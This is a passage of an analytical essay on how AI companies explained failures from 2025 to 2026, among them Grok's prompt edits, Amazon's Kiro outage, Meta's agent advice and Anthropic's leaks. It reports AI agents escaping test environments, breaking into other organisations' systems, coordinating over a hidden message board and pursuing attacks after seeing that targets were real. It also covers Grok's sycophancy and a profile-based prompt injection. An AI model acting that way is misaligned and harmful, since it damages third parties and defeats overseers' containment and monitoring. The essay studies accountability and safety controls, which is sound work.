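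By 11 July, Grok's answers had moved to the right on more than half of the 41 questions, especially those about government and the economy. About a third, or roughly 14, had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the Times article quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). The Decoder reported only that Grok "still leaned left" on those issues, which understates the leftward shift. The edits shifted Grok to the right overall, but clumsily. Digital Watch's *Musk's influence puts Grok at the centre of AI bias debate* reports that later changes moved it back towards neutral.

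The Times also asked the questions of a version that xAI sells to businesses, which runs without these political instructions. Its answers were much more neutral and similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. This is probably the strongest evidence in the analysis that the slant came from the instructions, though the business version could differ from the public one in other ways.

The Times reporters could test only prompts that xAI had published, which never included the old lines xAI blamed for the events of 8 July. Their survey questions also left out the thread that Grok reads when it replies on X. If they ran old prompts on a newer model, the results show how each prompt affects that model and may not match what users saw at the time. And 41 questions on American politics can't reveal much about Grok's behaviour on other subjects, such as South Africa. The rightward shift is still probably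 real, because its direction fits the added instructions.

xAI never called any of these edits unauthorized. In May it had said that telling Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic" violated its core values. According to Digital Watch, the authorised adjustments that followed included having Grok portray falling fertility as the greatest threat to civilisation, which sounds like a specific response on a political topic. If so, what xAI objected to in May may have been the missing approval more than the political instruction.

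Musk publicly promised the fix in June, and the edits followed his complaints, but that doesn't prove he ordered each one. Either way, mandatory review offers little protection here, because a second reviewer can stop an employee who acts alone but is unlikely to block a change that the owner has announced to his followers.

xAI deserves credit for making this analysis possible. In November 2025 Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), part of a comparison of AI companies by a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, recorded that xAI regularly released the full text of its prompts, including the one for the bot on X. Google DeepMind and Meta published nothing of the kind for their most advanced systems. Reporters could not have run the same experiment on them.

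### Who answers for a prompt change

In its *Risk Management Framework* of 20 August 2025, xAI (2025) named system prompts as one of its safeguards. These prompts give Grok "high priority instructions" to refuse requests for help with serious crimes. xAI also wrote that it designates "risk owners" responsible for reducing particular risks, and that it would let employees report breaches of the framework anonymously. It did not say who may edit a system prompt, who must approve the edit, or what prevents unapproved edits.

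The framework is mainly about catastrophes, such as a chatbot helping somebody build a biological weapon, so it can't be expected to cover every embarrassing reply. But the omission matters more for catastrophes. If xAI relies on the prompt to make Grok refuse dangerous requests, a person who can change the prompt on their own at 3:15 in the morning can also delete the instruction to refuse. Grok has other defences, including filters that block certain topics, so that deletion would not remove all its protection.

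xAI also wrote in the framework that after an incident it "may" carry out a post-mortem focused on "systemic factors (for example, safety culture)" that could have averted the event. That focus fits Reason's approach, but the word "may" leaves xAI free to skip the post-mortem.

xAI has revised the document at least twice. In the version dated 30 December 2025, xAI (2025) gave the risk owners periodic audits to carry out and described real-time monitoring with automatic alerts. In the version that took effect on 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) committed itself to investigating the causes of critical incidents, added reports from employees to the ways of discovering them, and listed insiders among the threats that its security has to withstand. It also wrote that it manages access on the principle of least privilege, which means giving people only the access their work requires. That is the closest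 any version comes to the problem of May 2025, but it appears in a passage about protecting personal data and users' content. The post-mortem is still optional, and the reference to safety culture has gone. Nothing in the three versions requires a second person to approve a change to a prompt.

The frameworks are policy statements, so this omission doesn't prove that xAI lacks such a control. Engineers may have set one up in May 2025 and seen no reason to mention it. But xAI had publicly promised one, and the frameworks could have repeated that promise in a sentence.

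xAI's public copy of Grok's prompts seems to have fallen behind the live version. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, found that xAI had apparently added new instructions against misuse to the live prompt in late August 2025 and published them only later. As of September 2026, xAI had last updated its collection of Grok prompts on GitHub on 18 November 2025, though it had updated other projects there that month. It more likely stopped publishing changes than left the prompts unchanged for ten months, since it had rewritten Grok's instructions several times in July 2025 alone.

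### Explanations since November 2025

In the same month as that last update, Grok began praising Musk absurdly. It claimed he was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and smarter than Einstein, and told one user that it would destroy Slovakia rather than disable Musk's brain. The Daily Dot reported that Musk replied on X that "adversarial prompting" had manipulated Grok, meaning that users had worded their questions to get such answers. Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* reported that posts from Grok's account then seemed to be disappearing. Like his remark in July, Musk's explanation moved the blame outside the company. Users do try to provoke Grok, but a chatbot on a public social network has to handle that every day.

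Around the turn of the year, users found that Grok would generate sexualized images of minors. According to KnowTechie, the Grok account called this a lapse in safeguards, and a member of xAI's technical staff said publicly that the team was tightening them. "Lapse" suggests that a working control failed briefly. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, owned xAI by the time it prepared to go public in 2026. It told investors that Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes, which have reduced safety filters, had generated explicit images of people without their consent, including content involving minors. It had also reserved over $500 million for possible litigation losses. These details come from OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026), a machine-written summary in a database of AI incidents, so the filing's exact wording may differ. If the summary is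 right, SpaceX told investors that xAI had deliberately weakened the filters in those modes, which is a more useful explanation than a lapse.

Devin Kim, who joined xAI as an engineer in 2024 and now runs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, sued xAI and SpaceX in June 2026, alleging that they fired him for raising safety concerns. He says that Musk expected proper safety testing, but that Jimmy Ba, the xAI cofounder who supervised Kim, ignored this and rejected safeguards, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns*. In the complaint, Kim cites MechaHitler as proof that his warnings were right. Mint's *Former xAI engineer claims he was fired for raising safety concerns* reports Kim's account alongside xAI's explanation about deprecated code.

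Kim's allegations are untested, he is seeking damages, and neither company immediately commented. He too blames an individual, though one of the most senior people at xAI. If he is right, old code would explain how the bad instructions reached Grok on 7 July, and a manager's decisions would help explain why nothing stopped the replies. Musk's control of xAI would also be in doubt, since by Kim's account a cofounder could disregard his safety instructions.

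In August 2026 users discovered that Grok would repeat whatever they wrote in their X profiles. They filled the profiles with false accusations against Musk and calls for his assassination, and Grok posted them. When asked what had happened, Grok blamed a "prompt-injection glitch". In prompt injection, instructions hidden in the material a model reads take over its behaviour. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* reported that neither xAI nor Musk had issued a formal statement. Grok's explanation is plausible, but it doesn't identify which safeguard failed or who was responsible for it, and users had already shown publicly how the trick worked.

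## Early 2026: "human error" at Amazon, Meta and Anthropic

In early 2026 three other companies blamed human mistakes for failures involving AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks by taking actions such as running commands or posting messages. At Amazon and Meta the failures happened inside the company, so outsiders had nothing like Grok's prompt to read. Most of what they learned came from leaked documents and anonymous employees.

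### Amazon and the December outage

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, sells an AI agent called Kiro that writes and runs code. On 19 February 2026 the Financial Times reported that AWS engineers had let Kiro make changes to a live system in mid-December. Four people familiar with the matter said Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted a customer-facing service for 13 hours. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, employees also described a second outage involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer. A senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

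Amazon replied on its website the next day that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It blamed a "misconfigured role" (a set of permissions assigned to a person or program) and said the same thing could have happened with any tool. The interruption had affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer had asked about it.

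Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before it acts. If both statements are true, at least three decisions made the outage possible. Someone gave the engineer's role too many permissions. The engineer let Kiro act, either by approving the deletion or by setting Kiro not to ask. And Amazon allowed one person to make such a change without a colleague's approval. "User error" fits the engineer's decision. It is a weaker description of the excessive permissions, which the engineer may not have chosen, and it doesn't describe the lack of a required second approval.

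The Financial Times reported that Amazon normally required a second person's approval, but the engineers in both outages had not needed it. AWS had also treated its AI tools as extensions of the people operating them, with the same permissions. After the December outage, AWS added staff training and "mandatory peer review for production access" ("production" means the live systems). The new requirement implies that Amazon had not enforced peer review for this engineer's role before.

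"Peer review for production access" could mean that a colleague must approve each change, or only that a colleague must approve an engineer's request to enter the live system. The second arrangement is much weaker when the engineer uses an AI agent, because the colleague would not see what the agent later proposed to delete.

flyingpenguin's *AWS in Panic Mode to Coverup AI Caused Outage*, a hostile blog post, argued that a company doesn't add mandatory review "over nothing", so the earlier guardrails must have failed. That is a fair inference. It would be a mistake, however, to treat every new safeguard as a damaging confession, because companies would then have a reason to add safeguards quietly or not at all. Amazon did name the control it had added, which is more than xAI had managed in May 2025 with its "additional checks and measures".

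Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". After GeekWire reported the denial, an AWS spokesperson told the site that the second event had taken place elsewhere within Amazon. Amazon was therefore denying only that the event had affected AWS, but many readers of its post would have concluded that there had been only one outage. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* also reported that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment.

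Opinion on Amazon's explanation was divided. LeadDev's *High-profile AWS outages highlight the risks of AI agents* (2026) said human error was "technically" probably the cause, but that the real problem was how much access companies were giving agents. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers generally shouldn't be able to run commands on live systems at all, and that nobody should have that much access without peer review, "AI or not". Her remark supports Amazon's claim that the tool was not the essential problem but undermines its suggestion that the user was.

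### Amazon's website in March

Amazon's shopping website then had four high-severity incidents in one week. NDTV, citing internal documents obtained by Business Insider, reported that a disruption on 2 March led to about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders, and that Amazon's Q tool was partly responsible. An outage on 5 March led to 6.3 million lost orders.

Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the technology behind Amazon's website, told staff that the site's availability had "not been good recently". An internal briefing described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* quotes the briefing as saying that for some new uses of generative AI, "best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established". Roytburg's *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*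 (2026) reports that the Financial Times saw two versions of the briefing, and that the reference to AI was deleted before the meeting on 10 March.

Amazon answered that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools and that none had involved "AI-written code". In that one incident, it said, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon's answer doesn't quite contradict the briefing, because a change that an engineer writes on an AI tool's advice is AI-assisted but contains no AI-written code. The deletion could have corrected an overstatement or removed an embarrassing admission. Amazon said that the Financial Times had corrected some of its first assertions, so the newspaper's account is also open to question.

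Amazon's March statement was also more candid than its February one. It still blamed a "user error" but acknowledged in the same sentence that Amazon's own systems had let the mistake do more damage than they should have.

According to the internal documents, the larger outage, on 5 March, followed a change that somebody had released to the live system without the formal documentation and approval process. Nobody appears to have linked that change to AI, which supports Amazon's claim that AI was not behind most of the trouble. But less than three months earlier, an AWS engineer had changed a live system without a second approval. AWS had added compulsory review by late February, yet a change could still reach the shopping site without such review. James Reason's model organisations looked for the same weakness elsewhere after a failure, whereas Amazon seems to have fixed it only in the division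 where it had appeared.

Treadwell announced a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 of the most important retail systems. It would deliberately slow changes through what he called "controlled friction". Engineers had to get two people to review each change, record it in an internal approval tool and pass automated reliability checks. Treadwell described these requirements as temporary and promised "more durable solutions" that would combine fixed rules with AI-based checks. The fixed rules matter more here because AI guardrails are "suggestions rather than hard boundaries", according to Andrew Cornwall, an analyst at Forrester Research who spoke to TechTarget.

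The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reported that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior colleague to approve AI-assisted changes. Amazon also rejected this claim, telling Canadian Occupational Safety that it was inaccurate (*Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages*). The denial and the reset can both be genuine, since a rule that two people must review every change to an important system applies whether or not the engineer used AI. Such a rule is also better than one that covers only AI-assisted changes, which depends on engineers admitting that they used AI.

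However, Amazon's reviewers may not read everything they approve. In *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database* (Nolan, 2026), an anonymous Amazon engineer said that people rely on AI so heavily that "they stop reviewing the code altogether". Amazon had also cut about 30,000 corporate jobs since October, and Roytburg contrasted those cuts with the company's new need for human checks. Thinner staffing is a plausible latent condition, but nobody has shown that it caused any of these outages, and most of the October cuts were to middle managers.

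### Wrong advice at Meta

In March 2026, an employee at Meta posted a technical question on an internal forum. The Information, which had seen an incident report, wrote that a software engineer used an in-house AI agent to analyse the question, and that the agent posted a reply on the forum without approval. An employee followed the agent's advice, which was wrong, and exposed large amounts of company and user data for about two hours to engineers who were not authorised to see it. Meta rated the incident "Sev 1", its second-highest severity level, according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*.

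Tracy Clayton, a Meta spokesman, said the agent had taken no action except to answer a question. He said the incident would not have happened had "the engineer that acted on that known better, or did other checks". He added that a disclaimer had identified the author as a bot, and that the employee's reply in the thread showed that they knew this. Meta also argued that a human colleague could have given equally bad advice.

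Clayton's remark is harsher on an individual than anything Amazon published. If the engineer who acted had also asked the question, as ITPro's account suggests, it is also rather unfair, because people ask questions on a forum when they don't know the answer. The disclaimer showed who had written the advice but not that it was wrong. By Reason's test, another engineer in the same position might easily have followed plausible instructions on the company's own forum. The engineer is close to what Elish called a moral crumple zone.

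Clayton's description of the agent also omits the first failure, which was that the agent posted publicly when its user had asked only for an analysis. Either it had permission to post without confirmation or nothing enforced the restriction. A confirmation step would have given the engineer who called on the agent a chance to read the reply, and possibly catch the error, before anyone acted on it.

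The permissions of the person who followed the advice mattered more. If the question was how to fix a report that would not load, for example, the agent might have recommended removing a restriction on who could read the underlying data. That would fix the report but also expose everything else in the same store. An employee could apply that advice only if Meta's systems let one person widen access without approval from whoever was responsible for the data. Meta didn't publish the question or say which setting the employee had changed. But an exposure on this scale from one employee's action suggests that a preventive control was missing, even if the employee should have known better.

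Meta treated its quick Sev 1 response as proof that its data protections worked. This is a reasonable claim about detecting problems, since two hours is far shorter than the weeks during which ByteDance's intern allegedly interfered with the company's training runs. Clayton also said there was no evidence that anyone had abused the access and that "no user data was mishandled". That is consistent with the exposure if "mishandled" refers to what employees did with the data, but many users would object to unauthorised staff being able to open it at all.

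The Information's report focused on the agent, calling it "rogue", while ITPro's headline emphasised the engineer's trust in its advice. Neither description identifies the access setting that made the exposure possible. In Amazon's March incident, an engineer had also acted on bad advice from an AI tool, but Amazon at least conceded that its systems had allowed the mistake to spread.

Meta later had another internal data exposure. In April it began tracking activity on employees' work laptops, and WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* reported that, according to a security notice, employee data in 45,000 database tables had been exposed, including private conversations and performance information. Clayton said Meta had designed the programme with privacy safeguards and had no indication that staff had accessed data improperly. Some employees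 said they had warned about such risks. The two exposures may have had different causes, but the later one makes it harder to see the March incident as a single engineer's lapse.

### Anthropic's two disclosures

In late March 2026, Anthropic accidentally revealed draft material about an unreleased model. In a draft blog post that Fortune (2026) obtained, the company described "Capybara" as a new tier of model, larger and more capable than Opus, its most powerful tier until then. Information Age reported that Anthropic blamed human error.

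A few days later, Anthropic accidentally published source code for Claude Code, its programming agent. Companies that keep their code secret normally scramble it before release, so that a computer can run the program but people can't easily read it. *Inside Claude Code* reports that version 2.1.88, released on 30 March, included a source map, a file that can be used to turn the scrambled code back into the original. The security researcher Chaofan Shou noticed the file and made its contents public, more than 512,000 lines of code in 1,900 files. The files did not include the AI model or customers' data.

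An Anthropic spokesperson called this "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach" in a statement quoted by NDTV's *2026 Just Got Crazy*, and promised measures to prevent a repeat. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, wrote on X that "it's never an individual's fault - it's the process, the culture, or the infra[structure]", ITPro reported. He said the weakness was a manual release step that Anthropic should have automated better.

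Cherny's account is much more useful than the spokesperson's because it identifies the control that failed and implies a fix that outsiders can understand, such as a script that blocks the publication of any package containing a source map. It also lets the person who performed the step keep working without being accused.

An outside expert consulted by Fortune suspected that someone had taken a shortcut around the normal release safeguards. Anthropic denied this. If the denial is true, the employee broke no rule, but the safeguards themselves let the source map through, which is worse for the company. The expert similarly said that Anthropic apparently lacked the usual checks of a large company, comparing them to a vault that needs several keys.

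Prevention was especially important here because Anthropic couldn't undo the release. It removed the package promptly, but people had already copied the code more than 40,000 times. By contrast, a company can stop most of the harm from a bad system prompt by withdrawing it.

Cherny's claim that an individual is "never" to blame is too strong, since ByteDance's intern is a counterexample if the company's account of him is true. Blaming the process can also protect the people in charge of it, and Cherny leads the Claude Code team. He didn't say who had decided to leave the step manual, or whether anyone had asked to automate it before. Still, he accepted a fault in his own area when he could have left the matter at "human error".

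The earlier disclosure also weakens any claim that this was an isolated mistake. Revealing a draft announcement and publishing a program's source code are different errors, and a fix for one would not necessarily prevent the other. In both cases, though, no safeguard stopped confidential material from becoming public, so after the first, Anthropic had reason to check for other ways this could happen. It had only a few days to do so, much less time than xAI had between February and May 2025.

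### Protecting the tool

Amazon had a commercial reason to blame a person. GeekWire pointed out that Amazon sells AI agents to AWS customers as well as using them itself, so a story about an agent causing an outage was particularly unwelcome. Gizmodo reported that Amazon had been steering its engineers towards Kiro and away from rival tools, and suggested that this explained the company's defensiveness. Amazon told reporters that it was "a coincidence that AI tools were involved" and that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools.

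Amazon's incentive to blame human error is a reason to check its explanation, but the explanation could still be true. Blaming the user can also hurt the reputation of a company that sells cloud services, because its customers trust it to manage access to their systems. Amazon apparently chose to admit that it had misconfigured its own access controls rather than let customers think its agent was dangerous.

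Anthropic's statement protected the company from different suspicions. With the phrase "not a security breach," Anthropic assured customers that hackers hadn't broken in. By blaming "human error," it also implied that Claude hadn't made the mistake. Claude could plausibly have made it, since Nolan reported that AI wrote between 70% and 90% of the company's code. Cherny's reference to a manual step makes a human slip believable, but Anthropic published no record of the release that would let outsiders confirm it. Meta was not selling the agent that posted on its forum, so it had less to lose commercially, although it clearly wanted its employees to keep using such tools.

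The best evidence that a human decision can cause such a lapse comes from Alexey Grigorev, an engineer with no product to defend. He was using Claude Code to update a website when a setup mistake on his new laptop caused the agent to misidentify which systems were live. The agent erased the live site, including a database with years of course records. He recovered the data with help from AWS and wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" by letting it carry out the changes from start to finish, which removed the checks that should have prevented the deletion. Claude Code lets users decide which actions need their permission, and he had chosen to give it a lot of freedom.

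Grigorev controlled his own safeguards, but an Amazon engineer works with permissions set by other people and tools recommended by managers, often under a deadline. James Andersen, an analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy, told TechTarget that some of his clients complain of "lazy engineering", but he attributed it to developers who are under pressure to deliver faster and so give the AI too much freedom. In a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells code-checking software, 96% did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before adding it to a project. If about half of developers sometimes skip this check, a company can't plausibly treat skipping it as one engineer's failing.

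Gizmodo replied to Amazon that a person could have made the same error as Kiro, but didn't. This is a fair objection to the word "coincidence", because an engineer repairing a fault by hand would probably have hesitated before deleting the whole environment. Martin Neale, chief executive of the software company ICS.AI, told LeadDev that coding agents without oversight can "replicate mistakes at scale". There is some evidence that they also make more mistakes than people do. CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, examined 470 proposed changes to open-source software and found about 1.7 times as many problems in those written by AI as in those written by people. The company profits from such findings, and they concern faulty code rather than outages.

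Agents may therefore make failures more frequent without being their root cause. The December outage probably would not have happened without Kiro, but any engineer with the same role could have deleted the environment by hand. With narrower permissions and an enforced review of each change, a colleague would probably have stopped the proposal to delete everything, whether it came from a person or a program. This reasoning assumes that an agent stays within its permissions, which became harder to assume after July 2026, when companies had to explain agents that had left their test environments.

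## July to November 2026: who was blamed when AI agents left their test environments

Before releasing a model, AI developers measure how well it can attack computers, usually with some safeguards switched off to see its full ability. The model runs in a test environment, a closed system meant to keep it from reaching anything outside. In July 2026, agents running on two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Anthropic then searched its own records and disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. It added a fourth case in September. Meta and Google also disclosed incidents.

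According to Bloomberg, all four developers had incidents in tests that Irregular, an Israeli security company, oversaw for them. But Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI said its incidents involving Irregular were separate from the Hugging Face breach. Irregular's later admission therefore can't explain that breach, which was the most serious case. Critics and insiders have blamed it on the models, the staff who ran the tests and the executives above them.

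### Irregular's explanation

When Anthropic disclosed its incidents, it attributed the models' internet access to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular. Irregular admitted no fault in its first statement. A spokesperson told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the firm appreciated Anthropic's "collaboration and transparency" and looked forward to working together. In August Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, published an 11,000-word blog post about the future of AI security, which according to Bloomberg did not address what had gone wrong in the tests.

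Lahav was more direct at a Bloomberg event in London in November, where he blamed human error and time pressure at his company. He said the problem was that staff had not configured the barriers around certain tests as intended, not that models had subverted their safeguards. He called the fix "actually very straightforward" and said Irregular had made it "during the same day where everything happened".

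This explanation is better than most in this history. The head of the company gave it, did not blame a junior employee for the error, and identified the control that had failed. But he did not say who should have checked the barriers before each test, or why nobody did.

"Time pressure" is the more useful half of the admission. In James Reason's terms it is a latent condition, and a firm that rushes one test will probably rush others. Irregular's managers are at fault if they took on too much work, but developers share the blame if they wanted quick results so that they could release a model.

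The "same day" is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's dates. Anthropic's earliest incident happened in January 2026, others followed from April, and Irregular learned of the problem on 27 July. Lahav presumably meant that his staff fixed the problem the day they heard about it. By then some tests had been open to the internet, at least at times, for about six months. One person might have made a mistake in a template that colleagues then copied, but checking once whether a test machine could reach a public website would have exposed it.

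Lahav also has a commercial reason to prefer this explanation. Irregular sells access to a safe place to test dangerous models, and one of its investors, Sequoia, has praised the "unprecedented access" that developers give it. A wrong setting would embarrass the company, but staff could correct it quickly. If the models themselves tend to attack strangers whenever a barrier is missing, changing a setting would not fix that.

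There is evidence that AI agents misbehave even when nobody has misconfigured their test environment. The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access in its own tests. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe an agent in the institute's tests that submitted malicious code to a real public software project and invented online identities to vouch for it. The agent kept pressing the project's maintainer to accept the code even after it was found to be harmful. Lahav and the institute both argue that controlled internet access may be the best way to test some models. If they are right, developers will need models that behave acceptably when they have internet access.

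### Anthropic revises its account

Anthropic accepted more of the fault than the word "misunderstanding" suggests. In its July disclosure, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company wrote that both it and Irregular could have checked the internet connections beforehand, watched the tests live and read the records more carefully. It promised to approach the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This treats the contractor decently, although "as if" leaves open who was responsible.

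In its July account, Anthropic put less blame on the models. It had given each one a "capture the flag" exercise, which involved breaking into a fictional target to find a hidden piece of text, and had told it that it had no internet access. The company concluded that the incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools, and alignment means that a model acts as its developers intend.) On this view, people had set up the exercise incorrectly, and Claude had reasonably mistaken real companies for part of it. Anthropic contrasted this with OpenAI, whose models had exploited an unknown flaw to escape their test environment. It was also somewhat encouraged that its newest model had stopped on its own after concluding that its target was real.

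A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described a failure of operational security and two alignment problems. The company admitted that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, which is a single slice in Reason's Swiss cheese model. It had generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards, and tests run by outside partners were the biggest gap. Anthropic also wrote that its internal security had not contributed to the incidents. That may be true of its own computers, but it had still put models without their usual safeguards into somebody else's environment without verifying that the environment was closed.

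On 9 September Anthropic withdrew its central claim from July, conceding that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had written. Its researchers had since restarted the models from chosen points in the records and edited the evidence they saw to test whether their actions changed. Mythos 5, which had published malicious software that 15 outside systems then ran, kept attacking when the edits made it clearer that its surroundings were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognised its target as a real company and attacked anyway. In the reruns, it attacked much less often once researchers added signs that nobody had authorised the attack.

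The model whose restraint had encouraged Anthropic in July also did badly, continuing to attack in most runs when researchers restarted it. Anthropic now thought that the original stop "may have been a lucky outcome".

Anthropic called the two faults recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about applying these rates to the real world.

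Anthropic's revision is credible partly because it hurts the company, which sells Claude. The July version blamed a setting, which made the product look better. Anthropic still believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. But it had described milder forms of both faults in earlier documents about its models. A company that knows its models sometimes keep pursuing a goal in harmful ways has a strong reason to check the only barrier between them and the internet.

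### The warnings that OpenAI missed

OpenAI itself ran the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach, so it had no contractor to share the blame. Its technical report of 26 August shows that its staff had several chances to prevent the breach.

In late May, according to OpenAI, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. The agents should have been working separately and offline. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, and responders traced it to agents in a hacking test that were using the message board to move through OpenAI's network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) brought that advice to wider notice. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had knocked out an internal service, responders found that somebody had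 gained unauthorised control of it. They repaired the service, and OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July. The leaders of the response did not know about the message board or understand what it meant, although colleagues had identified it eight days earlier.

Agents reached the internet again the next day and compromised parts of Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI did not find out for about a week, and Fortune (2026) judged its monitoring inadequate. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether its own data was affected, and on 20 July it connected the attack to its agents.

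OpenAI did not blame the on-call staff who let the test continue on 27 June. It promised clearer rules on when to raise a concern, which teams must respond and who can stop a test, which implies that the old rules were unclear. Another responder with the same vague rules might well have made the same decision, which counts against blaming the staff under Reason's test. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, whereas in June staff apparently needed a reason to stop a test.

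On the same day, OpenAI published a shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In it, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", which is an admission of fault. In the technical report, it wrote that they "could have", which means only that there was an opportunity to respond earlier.

The missing monitor is harder to blame on anyone junior, because whoever decided which systems needed monitoring left this one out, deliberately or not. OpenAI already had software that reads the reasoning a model writes out as it works and flags misconduct. It covered most of the company's internal use of coding agents but did not run on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Switching off the filters that block hacking makes sense during a hacking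 test, since the point is to measure what the model can do. That reason doesn't apply to monitoring, because reading the model's reasoning would not have made it any worse at the exercise.

People had also designed the test that the agents were trying to cheat on. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 problems, and those 198 made up 93% of the problems that agents discussed on the message board. The test's creators had said that some of its problems might be impossible. OpenAI had trained the main model to be highly persistent, then gave it problems that may have had no solution, with no safe way to give up.

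### The employees' emails

Around the end of September, The New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the breach, worried that the company was not appropriately monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said that OpenAI added no security measures. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, said that the company took security concerns seriously, had internal channels for reporting them, recognised "a need to move faster" on security and had slowed some development.

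The Times's reporters saw the messages, so their evidence is much stronger than an anonymous recollection. Pusateri's reply, as the Times quoted it, is general and does not dispute the exchange. The Times disclosed that it is suing OpenAI over copyright. The best support for the employees is OpenAI's own earlier acknowledgment that its monitors were not running on the tests that went wrong.

If the report is accurate, the executives heard about a gap in the controls and accepted it to keep a schedule. "Human error" is the wrong term for that, because an error is unintentional. The executives may have had defensible reasons, since a large company receives many warnings and reporters hear mostly about those that came true. The emails as reported were about monitoring in general, and nothing suggests that the senders predicted an attack on another company. Employees also told the Times that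 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day decisions about security, but that doesn't establish that either of them answered the emails.

David Robinson, who led OpenAI's work on safety transparency, made a broader accusation in The Atlantic when he left after more than three years. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* summarises his essay. He argued that failures are bound to happen because OpenAI releases systems and fixes problems as they emerge, an approach it calls iterative deployment. He wanted the industry to learn from nuclear engineering and aviation, where overlapping safeguards keep any single machine failure or human error from causing a disaster.

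Outsiders can't easily test whether a company's culture is broken, but the emails strengthen Robinson's argument by showing what his criticism would look like in practice. Two people pointed out a missing safeguard, and the release date took priority. Robinson also blamed himself a little, saying that he should have stayed and fought for change but that the company's speed made this next to impossible.

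Daniel Kokotajlo, who had exposed Microsoft's tests in India, told the Times that this was "in some sense" a problem specific to OpenAI, which seemed to have had very bad security and sloppy training. He added that other companies were not much better.

### Whether "rogue AI" is an excuse

In its first announcement, on 21 July, OpenAI said that its models had carried out the attack. Two days later NPR headlined its story *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*. A TechCrunch article, quoted in the blog post *AI vendors can't be trusted to secure their systems*, instead described OpenAI's "human mistake" in configuring the test environment. In September, *New Report Alleges That OpenAI’s Rogue-AI Attack Was Actually a Human Failure* (Bolt, 2026), on the conservative site Townhall, described a report that attributed the breach to human error and denied that it was a rogue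 AI attack.

Calling an AI agent "rogue" takes attention away from whoever failed to supervise it. It can also flatter the company by implying that its model is very capable. When Meta blamed an engineer for its data exposure in March, Futurism wondered whether companies in that position play an incident down from embarrassment or play it up to create hype, while a story about a rogue agent lets a company do some of both.

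Dana Simberkoff, the chief risk officer of the software company AvePoint, wrote in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* that "We did not intend for the model to go there" is not a defensible control. Scientific American quoted the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn as saying, "You're building the AI. You have to be able to contain it."

OpenAI used a mild form of the excuse in its technical report, where it called the breach an outlier caused by a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". It listed impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents, but according to its own timeline, all three had already occurred together in training runs in May. In a Fortune article, Helen Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, also disputed that the breach was unexpected, writing that AI developers had long expected an incident like this one.

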